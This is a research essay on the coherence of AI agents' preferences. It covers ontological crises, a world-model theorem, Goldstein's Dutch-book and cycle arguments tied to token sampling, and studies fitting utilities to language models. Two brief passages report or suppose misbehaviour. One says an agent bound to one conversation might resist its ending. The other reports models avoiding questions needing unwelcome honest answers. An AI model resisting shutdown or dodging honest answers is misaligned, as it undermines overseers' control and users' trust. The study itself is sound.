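A language-model agent can describe outcomes in text. When asked to book a trip, it might write that one plan arrives by noon and costs $50, while another leaves time for lunch. Nobody listed these outcomes in advance, and the agent can compare almost anything it can put into words. But the text alone doesn't determine which descriptions refer to the same outcome. "Arrives by noon" and "takes all morning" might describe the same journey and still lead to different choices, because the agent isn't designed to give that journey a single value. The agent's choice may also not depend on the description it wrote.

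| System | Fixed by designers | Supplied by training | What it can evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules; scores for win, draw and loss | Move probabilities and position values | Legal positions, by expected score |
| MuZero | Source of reward; search procedure | Hidden states and predictions about them | Imagined sequences of actions, by predicted reward |
| Q-learning agent | Source of reward; available actions | One value for each situation and action | Actions available now, by expected reward |
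| Richens and colleagues' planner | States, actions and form of goals | Probabilities of moving between states | Plans for a goal that someone supplies |
| Language-model agent | Vocabulary, tools and surrounding software | Descriptions of outcomes and their influence on choices | Whatever it can describe in text |

### When an agent replaces its model

If designers define a system's goal in terms of its model of the world, the goal may no longer be defined when the system adopts a better model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that an agent uses to describe its environment. He imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model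 may not contain atoms. Its utility function would then have nothing to apply to, and the agent couldn't plan for its goal until something translated that function into the new model.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. MuZero avoids it similarly, since its reward comes from outside and its hidden states can change throughout training. De Blanc finds defining utility over inputs unsatisfactory because designers usually care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

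He proposes a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state s, the map gives a probability φ(t | s) to each old state t, and the new utility is the average of the old ones:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U_old(t)

The map should let either model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

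De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. A computer search found a map that matches the new corridor's ends with the old ones and sends the new middle location to each of the two old inner locations with probability about one half. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and everywhere else has 0, so the agent still goes there.

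A case where one old state splits into two shows what the method leaves open. Suppose a traveller's old model has a single state for an afternoon in Berkeley, with a utility of 5. Its new model has a sunny afternoon, with a probability of 0.75, and a rainy one, with a probability of 0.25. The natural map sends both to the old state, so both get a utility of 5 and the traveller remains indifferent to the weather. But Jeffrey and Bolker's averaging rule requires only that the two new values average to the old 5:

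0.75 × U(sunny) + 0.25 × U(rainy) = 5

Utilities of 5 and 5 satisfy this, but so do 6 and 2, as well as 4 and 8, which would make the traveller prefer rain. All three pairs are internally consistent and agree with the old utility. Something other than coherence, such as the designer's map or further training, therefore determines whether the traveller starts to care about the weather and which weather they prefer.

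An agent can also lose a preference when its model changes. If two old states had utilities of 6 and 2, and a single new state maps to each with a probability of one half, the new state gets a utility of 4. The agent can then no longer act on the difference between the two old states.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones. It also needs an explicit utility function, which nobody writes into a language model. The problem it addresses is more general, because an agent's learned model can change what its goal refers to while its architecture stays the same.

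### What a competent agent has to know

MuZero learned to predict rewards because its designers trained it to. Richens and colleagues ask whether a sufficiently competent agent must learn to predict its environment even if nobody trains it to. Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the current state, and its policy gives exactly one action for each history and goal.

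The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)

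If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. By the theorem, anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probabilities of its world.

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with an unknown probability. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. If it starts with action a, it must then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times. If it starts with action b, the door must open more than k times in ten pushes. A perfect robot chooses the action more likely to succeed, so we repeat the test with larger values of k until it switches from b to a.

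If the door opens 70% of the time, the probability that it opens at most six times in ten pushes is about 0.35, and the probability that it opens at most seven times is about 0.62. The robot therefore switches at k = 7, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.7 without examining the robot's internals. The robot would also switch at 7 if the door opened 68% of the time, so telling the two doors apart takes more pushes.

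If P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten pushes correspond to a goal of depth 21. For a perfect agent and a door that opens 70% of the time, the largest possible error is about 0.145 at that depth and about 0.046 at depth 201. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 201 its largest possible error is also about 0.145. Even unreliable success at long tasks therefore implies a fairly accurate model. The agent may still know little about rare events, since a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

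The result doesn't hold for myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices can't be used to narrow down how likely an action is to produce a given outcome. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. For example, if pushing and pulling a door are equally likely to open it, pushing is a best choice whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%.

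The experiment with the 20-state world tested the recovery procedure. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents already planned with explicit models, so the experiment doesn't show that a model-free agent would develop one. The paper also cites other work suggesting that some model-free agents learn implicit models and even plan.

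The theorem takes the states as given, since they appear in the definition of the world and in every goal. It shows that a competent agent must know how these states lead to one another, but not where the list of states comes from. If the states and goals include cities but not weather, an agent can travel competently without knowing anything about weather. If people also expect it to reach Berkeley in dry weather, it must learn how the weather changes. A wider range of goals therefore forces an agent to make finer distinctions, but whoever sets the goals has already made those distinctions.

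Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't fully observe the state, and the same dependence remains. Agents that choose at random must still learn the probabilities, because an agent with δ below one half must usually favour the better option when the two options differ enough. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Its goals still refer to the true states, so it must know their probabilities to choose well, although it may achieve a goal without realising it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

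The theorem also doesn't show that an agent has coherent preferences of its own. A traveller might be able to reach San Francisco, San Jose or Berkeley on request and still go round in a circle when choosing its own destinations. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent obeys any rationality axioms. They contrast their result with Savage's theorem, whose probabilities come from the agent's preferences and needn't match its environment. Training for competence and pressure toward coherence can therefore have separate effects. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information for planning.

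### Shared representations and shared concerns

If networks with different designs and training learned the same internal distinctions, neither explanation would need to account for them separately in each system. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become larger and more capable. They expected this convergence even among networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

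To test this, researchers give two networks the same items and compare how each arranges them. One method lists each item's nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. If one network places pear, quince and cherry closest to apple, and the other places pear, quince and banana closest, they agree on two of the three. Other methods compare the similarities among all the items at once.

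*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. But according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), work by Gröger and colleagues in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may reflect chance correlations, which can arise more easily in larger models.

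Researchers also disagree about which kind of similarity survives closer checks. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) mentions a result in which convergence in overall geometry largely disappears but agreement about nearest neighbours persists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes this. After calibrating its comparisons of vision and language models, it still finds convergence in how items relate to one another, both among neighbours and across the whole set. This convergence generally grows with the models' capacity but weakens substantially under stricter measures of distance. Both results fit the view that networks converge on which things are alike, but not on exactly how alike they are.

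Some of the similarity may come from design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity score of 0.612. Untrained models with random weights scored higher, at 0.864, presumably because their layouts are similar. A high score alone therefore isn't evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. Among the trained models, agreement was concentrated in the layers before a decision and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This suggests that models can represent a problem similarly and still process it differently.

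Training offers other explanations. Networks may pick up the same statistical patterns from similar data, and *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses the possibility that the usual training method favours simple representations. None of these explanations involves removing inconsistent preferences. Researchers also have little evidence yet about the representations that matter most for choosing between outcomes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions.

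Even if two systems came to represent the world in the same way, they could still pursue different outcomes. Suppose we trained a second copy of AlphaZero with the scores for winning and losing reversed. Both copies would need to recognise which side was ahead, so they might represent chess positions in much the same way, but one would play to win and the other to lose. Systems can also pursue the same outcome with very different representations. AlphaZero and the version of Stockfish it faced both played to win, but Stockfish judged positions by hand-designed features, such as pawn structure and king safety, and searched about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero used a learned network and searched about 80,000.

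A network could represent a distinction that plays no part in its choices, just as the booking program stored the weather without it ever affecting a booking. Researchers can test whether a representation affects the network's choices by altering it. Richens and colleagues describe studies that alter the part of a network representing the state of a game, then check whether the network's moves change as if the game itself had changed.

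## How choosing the next word affects consistency

A network's representations affect the world only through the words the system prints. Goldstein argues that the last step, choosing those words, makes language models incoherent, however well they represent the world. His argument depends only on word prediction and the output rule, so it should apply to systems of any size that work this way.

At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The output rule then either picks the most likely token (greedy selection) or uses the probabilities to draw one at random (sampling). The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again. ChatGPT samples, after discarding the least likely tokens. Raising a setting called temperature makes the less likely tokens appear more often.

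### Three bets and a certain loss

Let A and B be two events that can't both happen, such as two different horses winning the same race. Goldstein imagines a model that divides its probability among three views of how likely A and B are.

| View | Model's probability for this view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

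Each view is coherent because its figures for A and B add up to its figure for "A or B". The most likely answer for A is "30%", with a probability of 0.4, and the most likely answer for B is "40%". For "A or B", the most likely answer is "30%" rather than "70%", because the second and third views both give "30%" and have a combined probability of 0.6. Greedy selection therefore outputs 30%, 40% and 30%, which is incoherent because 30% and 40% add up to 70%.

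Now someone asks the model, in separate prompts, at what price it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100. If its probabilities follow the same pattern, it gives $30 for A, $40 for B and $30 for "A or B". It then buys the bets on A and B for a total of $70 and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30. If either event happens, the model collects $100 on that event and pays out $100 on "A or B". If neither happens, no bet pays out. The model loses $40 in every case, so this is a Dutch book.

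A person unsure which of the three views is right would normally average them, giving more weight to the likelier ones. That gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up. Averages of coherent views always add up this way, but the most likely answers may not, so the output rule causes the loss in this example. If software read the network's probabilities and printed the average price instead, the same network would bet coherently.

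### A cycle from four rankings

Goldstein's second example concerns preferences. The model chooses between two of three actions at a time, and its token probabilities reflect four possible rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When the choice is between A and B, the first and third rankings put A higher, so "A" has a probability of 0.6. The first two rankings put B above C and the last three put C above A, so "B" and "C" also have a probability of 0.6 in those choices. Greedy selection therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and a trader who charges a cent for each swap can keep taking money from the model by offering swaps around this cycle.

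The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in majority voting in the eighteenth century. Even if every voter ranks the options consistently, the majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A language model might acquire such probabilities by learning to predict what a divided population would write. Its token probabilities would then resemble vote shares, and greedy selection would pick the majority's choice from each pair. This would fit Chawla and colleagues' proposal that models absorb several orderings from their training text.

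Sampling makes the cycle less regular. With these probabilities, the model accepts all three swaps in a row about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Goldstein thinks sampling is worse overall, because two rankings are then enough to produce a cycle. Some pairs of rankings can't produce one, though. If the model alternates between A, B, C and A, C, B, it always puts A first, so its three choices never form a cycle. A trader could still charge the model for swapping B for C and then for swapping back, whenever it agreed to both.

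### How much uncertainty the argument needs

Both examples depend on the model being uncertain enough. In a footnote, Goldstein gives the condition for the betting case, which is that the most likely view has a probability below one half. The same limit matters for preferences. Suppose the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.51. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with a probability of at least 0.51, so greedy choices follow the ranking and no cycle can arise.

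Goldstein considers the reply that a rational model would be certain about likelihoods and preferences. He answers that training penalises extreme predictions, and that there is no reason to expect a network trained on varied text to be certain about these topics when it is uncertain about everything else. This is a good answer if the system samples, because then its choices are consistent only if the model is nearly certain. Under greedy selection, the model only has to give the same option a probability just over half each time, so consistency doesn't require extreme predictions.

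There may be no cycle even when no ranking has a majority. For example, a model might give the ranking ABC (A first, C last) a probability of 0.3, ACB and BAC 0.2 each, and the other three rankings 0.1 each. Then A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, and A beats C by 0.7 to 0.3. This model covers all six rankings without a cycle, contrary to Goldstein's claim that a model is guaranteed to have one somewhere if it spreads its probability over enough rankings. A cycle also requires the rankings to disagree in a particular pattern.

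Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, provide evidence about how uncertain one real model is. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges, asking each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against each model at its own probabilities. This profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, and about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2.

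GPT-OSS-120B answered each question five times, and its five answers were identical for 95% of the questions. If no answer had more than half of the probability, five independent attempts would all agree at most about 6% of the time. So for most of these questions, one answer had a clear majority of the probability. Yet a trader could guarantee a profit of at least 0.1% of the stakes on 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. Averaging the five answers reduced the incoherence only modestly. Uncertainty about what to answer therefore can't be the main cause of the incoherence here, although the test covers one model and one kind of forecast.

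### Whether the probabilities follow meaning

Goldstein's other premise, which he calls semantic coherence, is that token probabilities depend on what the text means. For example, the probability of "yes" after "is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" after "is A not true?". *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets out a related test, called extensionality, of whether a model assigns probabilities to events or to descriptions of them. Goldstein treats semantic coherence as a requirement of ideal rationality, so he is claiming that a model that meets this requirement will fail another in its outputs.

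GPT-OSS-120B seems to fail the first requirement. Suppose it gives more than two thirds of the probability to one answer about A, one about B and one about "A or B". If these probabilities came from a set of coherent views, as in the betting table, the views that reject at least one of the three answers would have a total probability below 1. Some view would then contain all three, so the answers for A and B would have to sum to the answer for "A or B". In one case that Andrews and Sarkar report, the stated probabilities of two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the probability of the combined range was 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. Adding an irrelevant remark that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning also made the forecasts less coherent.

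*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives an older example, in which ChatGPT failed to recognise that differently worded statements were equivalent and so was open to Dutch books. In these cases, models are incoherent because Goldstein's premise does not hold for them. His mechanism would matter more for future models if training made their probabilities follow meaning more closely. As one sign that training does this, he mentions that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at answering questions that reversed the order of a fact in its training data.

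He also considers whether a model could make its outputs consistent by violating semantic coherence. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each. Semantic coherence then requires a probability of 0.8 for "yes" to "A or B", so greedy selection prints "no", "no" and "yes", which are inconsistent. The model could instead treat A and B as primary questions and derive its answer to "A or B" from the answers it would print for them. It would then give "no" a probability of 0.51 or even 1 for "A or B", and print "no" for all three.

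Goldstein objects that this would make the model worse at predicting text, because people who accept A usually also accept "A or B". He presents this as a question for experiments, not a proof that no network could work this way. The objection is also weaker for later stages of training, which may reward a good answer even if it isn't the most likely continuation.

### The model and the conversation

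In both examples, each question starts a new conversation. If the conversation already contains the answers 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model may treat 70% as the only possible answer for "A or B". Goldstein therefore distinguishes two candidates for the agent, the underlying model and a single conversation with it. His argument is only about the model.

Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, except when that would contradict its earlier answers in the same conversation. If it is asked about A and B and then about B and C, it picks A and then B, so it must pick A over C to stay consistent. If the first two questions are B against C and C against A, it must then pick B over A. If they are C against A and A against B, it must then pick C over B. Each conversation ends with a transitive ranking, but the order of the questions determines which of the three rankings it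 is.

Goldstein compares this with resolute choice, in which a person sticks to an earlier decision even when their present preferences favour something else. He leaves open whether the preferences in such a conversation are coherent, or are incoherent but overridden by its first choices. The difference may not matter for avoiding losses, just as Thornley's agent could keep its preferential gaps and avoid money pumps by remembering what it had turned down. But it does matter who bears the losses, because if a company runs a purchasing model in thousands of conversations that share one bank account, a trader can drain the account by making one swap in each.

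Andrews and Sarkar found that the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's answers depended heavily on which questions shared a prompt. When they asked about all 14 ranges in one prompt, its incoherence fell almost to zero, to about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event and its complement together also made the answers more coherent, but pairing events without that close logical link made them less coherent.

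Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from hostile AI systems, and that keeping conversations short might make this easier. A system could avoid being exploited this way if it kept a record of its trades and consulted it in every conversation. He also expects that an agent that exists only within one conversation might resist having it end, since the agent in the next conversation could have different preferences.

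### The output rule as a model of choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, start from the same output rule and use it to measure preferences. They require the model to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B". If uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of printing that token is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

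This has the same form as the conditional logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s to analyse people's choices. In that model, a chooser assigns each option a utility, adds a random disturbance to each utility, and takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token gives the same probabilities as choosing the highest uᵢ + τεᵢ, where the disturbances εᵢ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. Economists have to infer utilities from people's choices, but anyone with an open-weight model can read its logits directly.

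With two options, and leaving aside any other tokens, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

The probability of choosing A over B is above one half exactly when u_A is greater than u_B. Suppose the utilities stay the same whichever pair is offered. If the model usually picks A over B and B over C, then u_A > u_B > u_C, so it must usually pick A over C. Its majority choices are therefore transitive at every temperature, and so are its greedy choices.

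Suppose options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The model then picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. If we rank all three options by their utilities plus disturbances, the most likely ranking is A, B, C, but it comes up only 49% of the time, and each of the other five rankings sometimes appears. The majority choices still contain no cycle.

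Goldstein's cycle therefore requires utilities that change with the options offered. At a temperature of 1, choosing one option over another 60% of the time corresponds to a utility gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If A is 0.405 above B and B is 0.405 above C, then A is 0.81 above C and should be chosen over C 69% of the time. In his table, A is chosen only 40% of the time. The output rule allows utilities to change in this way because the network computes its logits from the whole prompt, but the rule doesn't require them to change.

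The equivalence doesn't show that a language model has preferences, because we could write any positive probabilities in this form, including those for "dull", "fascinating" and "irrelevant" as the next word of a sentence. As with Shah's utility function, which can be constructed to fit any behaviour, the claim has content only if it requires something to stay fixed. Buchanan and Foster accept this, and say that the consistency conditions they test don't follow automatically from the architecture.

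### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models that answer without reasoning first. Seven are open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The others are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All are smaller or older than the strongest models Andrews and Sarkar tested.

Each prompt offered two portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. One might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with 20%. The researchers sent each prompt to the model in a separate session. They read the logits of the open-weight models, and for most tests of the other models they estimated probabilities from 20 to 50 repeated answers.

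They also showed each pair with the labels swapped, to separate the effect of the portfolio from the effect of its label. Suppose portfolio P raises the logit of its label by 1 relative to Q, and the label "A" has a logit 1.5 higher than "B" regardless of the portfolios. The logit for "A" is then 2.5 higher than the logit for "B" when P is labelled "A", and 0.5 higher when Q is. Half the difference between these gaps is 1, which is the preference for P without the label's effect.

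After this correction, every model always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. To test transitivity, the researchers took sets of three portfolios where a model preferred A to B and B to C, and checked whether it also preferred A to C. A model that chose at random would pass half of these tests. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7%, and the other eleven models passed between 95.7% and 100%. A third of the comparisons in this test had a clearly better option, which makes cycles less likely.

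The portfolios' labels affected the models' choices much more than they should have. When both portfolios were identical, Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put almost all their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster note that this has no economic consequence, because either answer gives the same portfolio. But among the open-weight models, label position also determined 14% of the choices that traded return against risk and 42% of those between portfolios the model should have found about equally good. It determined none of the choices where one option was clearly better.

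This position bias can create a cycle of preferences. If three portfolios are nearly equal and the model picks whichever comes first, a trader can offer A or B, then B or C, then C or A, and collect a fee each time. The transitivity scores don't reflect this cycle because the correction removes the bias before scoring.

Another test added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both others. This shouldn't change the odds between the original two, and it wouldn't if their utilities stayed fixed. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a single menu, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 by a factor of about 1.2. The test favours models with weak preferences, since their odds have less room to move, and Llama 3.1 8B responded least to differences in return.

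These models' utilities therefore shift with the menu of options, as Goldstein's cycle requires, but the shifts mostly change how strongly a model prefers an option and rarely change which one it prefers. His mechanism is possible, but it seldom produces a cycle in this setting.

The researchers also estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. By these estimates, Qwen would prefer a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30% to a 5% return with 10%, while Ministral would prefer the safer portfolio.

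This result bears on Goldstein's further claim that a language model's behaviour is best explained by its token probabilities, not by beliefs and desires. He contrasts this with people, who generally pursue what they want and whose lapses psychologists can explain as noise or specific biases. But the token probabilities need explaining too. The simple utility function accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected logit gaps. With randomly drawn menus, the figure fell to between 48% and 71%, so the function is useful but leaves out a good deal.

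Goldstein also considers whether a network might have coherent beliefs that its outputs don't show. Researchers have trained classifiers to estimate from a network's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and these estimates sometimes differ from the network's output. He replies that beliefs have to combine with desires to guide action, whereas these systems select outputs by their probability. He grants that a network could in principle develop internal beliefs and utilities that control its token probabilities, but he thinks its outputs would still be incoherent. That claim depends on the same two premises as his examples.

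### What fine-tuning and reasoning change

Goldstein sets fine-tuning aside, but fine-tuning can change the token probabilities enough to remove his examples. It can do this by raising the probability of one ranking above one half or by making the logits follow fixed utilities.

Buchanan and Foster chose a value of β and trained Llama 3.1 8B until its logit gaps matched the utility differences this value implied. The training also penalised cycles and choices that changed with the options' labels or the addition of a dominated third option. On new menus, a model with a target β of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and one with a target of 0.0045 had an estimated β of 0.00456. In both models, the score for treating identical portfolios equally rose from 0.836 to about 0.99. Since the network design and output rule stayed the same, position bias is not a fixed result of the architecture.

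The same experiment provides less evidence about cycles, because Llama already passed 99.4% of the transitivity tests. One fine-tuned model passed all of them, but the more risk-averse one passed 95.8%, despite the penalty for cycles. It also scored lower than the original model with a dominated third option (0.800 versus 0.920). All the new menus were also choices between portfolios, so the experiment doesn't test whether the improvements extend to other decisions.

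Goldstein's claim that choosing a likely continuation can't replace calculating expected value is harder to defend when a model reasons before answering. The model could write out the three views from the betting example, weight them, and print 21%. It would still produce each word from token probabilities, but the text would contain the calculation. Its consistency would then depend on how it distributes probability over final answers. A cycle can still arise if its reasoning produces different rankings in different prompts.

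The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Andrews cites a study in which models' choices fit the axioms of expected utility substantially better when the models used more reasoning tokens, and reasoning also helped the GPT-5.4 models that Ajayi and colleagues tested. But when Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, position bias grew in all four and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the risk term held constant, the first position was worth about 4.5 extra percentage points of return without reasoning and about 14 with it.

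### What the output rule guarantees

Within a single prompt, the output rule guarantees a consistent ranking, because each option has one logit and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle. Greedy selection also gives the same answer whenever the probabilities are the same.

Sampling guarantees some variation between repeated attempts unless one answer has all the probability. If three options have fixed utilities of 2, 1 and 0, choosing once between each pair produces a cycle by chance about one time in eight. Sampling can also select a token that isn't one of the options, and Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter of its probability to such tokens. Outside researchers can't always remove this variation. For example, the services Andrews and Sarkar used to access the GPT-5.6 and Claude models didn't accept a temperature setting.

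The output rule doesn't guarantee that a model's majority choices will be consistent across separate prompts. They are transitive if the model's utilities stay fixed but can form a cycle if the utilities change, so only experiments can show how often a given model's choices form cycles. GPT-OSS 20B's majority choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas formed a cycle that noise couldn't explain, so its utilities for the three people must have depended on which two were in the prompt. The network computed these inconsistent utilities using weights set by training, and the output rule passed the inconsistency on to the choices.

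## Whether language models have coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. The paper concluded that the models' preferences are highly coherent and become more coherent with scale. Experiments from 2026 support this for some kinds of choice and contradict it for others.

### Fitting a utility to each outcome

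The researchers drew up the list of 500 outcomes themselves, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they also swapped the order of the options.

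They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome x as varying randomly around an average μ(x), with a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, ten dollars has an average of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should pick the kayak Φ(1/√2) = 76% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that best match the observed choices. The list allows nearly 125,000 pairs, so the researchers tested only some of them, concentrating on outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

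The fit tests coherence because its predicted majority choices always follow a single ranking, the order of the average utilities, just as they do with fixed logits. If a model's choices form a cycle, as GPT-OSS 20B's do in the Moral Machine dilemmas, the fitted utilities must mispredict at least one of those choices.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit, and found that accuracy rose with scale. By "scale" they mostly mean a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the trend is about capability more than size. They also drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's choices between them formed a cycle. The rate was under 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random.

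They treat their third measure, how confidently a model chose, as a sign of completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between all its options has complete preferences, and an agent with a preferential gap can still answer "A" every time if a prompt makes it choose. Finding a gap takes a test like the extra dollar on the Fabergé egg. The researchers say that greater confidence alone could reflect a random arrangement of preferences.

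They found other signs of coherence in more capable models. The utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the prompt didn't state the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for individual Democratic candidates. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome alone. Larger models therefore seem to assign each outcome a value that doesn't depend on the alternative, whereas Goldstein's cycle requires utilities that change with the options.

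Goldstein's version of the design explanation did not predict this trend, because he expected larger models to remain uncertain and so keep their cycles. He could reply that the cycles he describes require several conflicting rankings, and that few people disagree about asteroids. The pressure explanation predicts the trend only if training penalized inconsistency more in larger models. It is hard to see how training could have penalized inconsistent rankings of kayaks, so a defender of this explanation would have to argue that models learned consistency on other tasks and carried it over.

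Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' utilities become more alike as capability increases, and suspect that the models learn them from overlapping text. This hypothesis fits neither system design nor pressure toward rationality. A model could learn a consistent ranking from text without ever losing reward for an inconsistent one.

Later training can also change the ranking. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority vote on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The network's design stayed the same, so the design can't have determined which outcomes the model preferred. But the new questions used the same outcomes as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training can make a model's preferences depend on new distinctions.

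### Choosing a task and then doing it

When a model states a preference between hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, its choice has no consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave each choice a consequence by making the model do the task it picked. They tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models chose between questions of ten types, most of them from Quora. In another, they chose between work assignments from nine industries, taken from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

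On the questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles and had stronger preferences. A general index of capability had a correlation of −0.67 with the cycle rate and 0.51 with how far the fitted choice probabilities were from one half. These results replicate the link between capability and coherence using new options, newer models and choices that the models acted on.

The models had some preferences that their developers probably didn't intend. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that would lead to similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every type of question that people had asked. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The researchers estimated that, with other features held constant, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven.

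In a third experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering.

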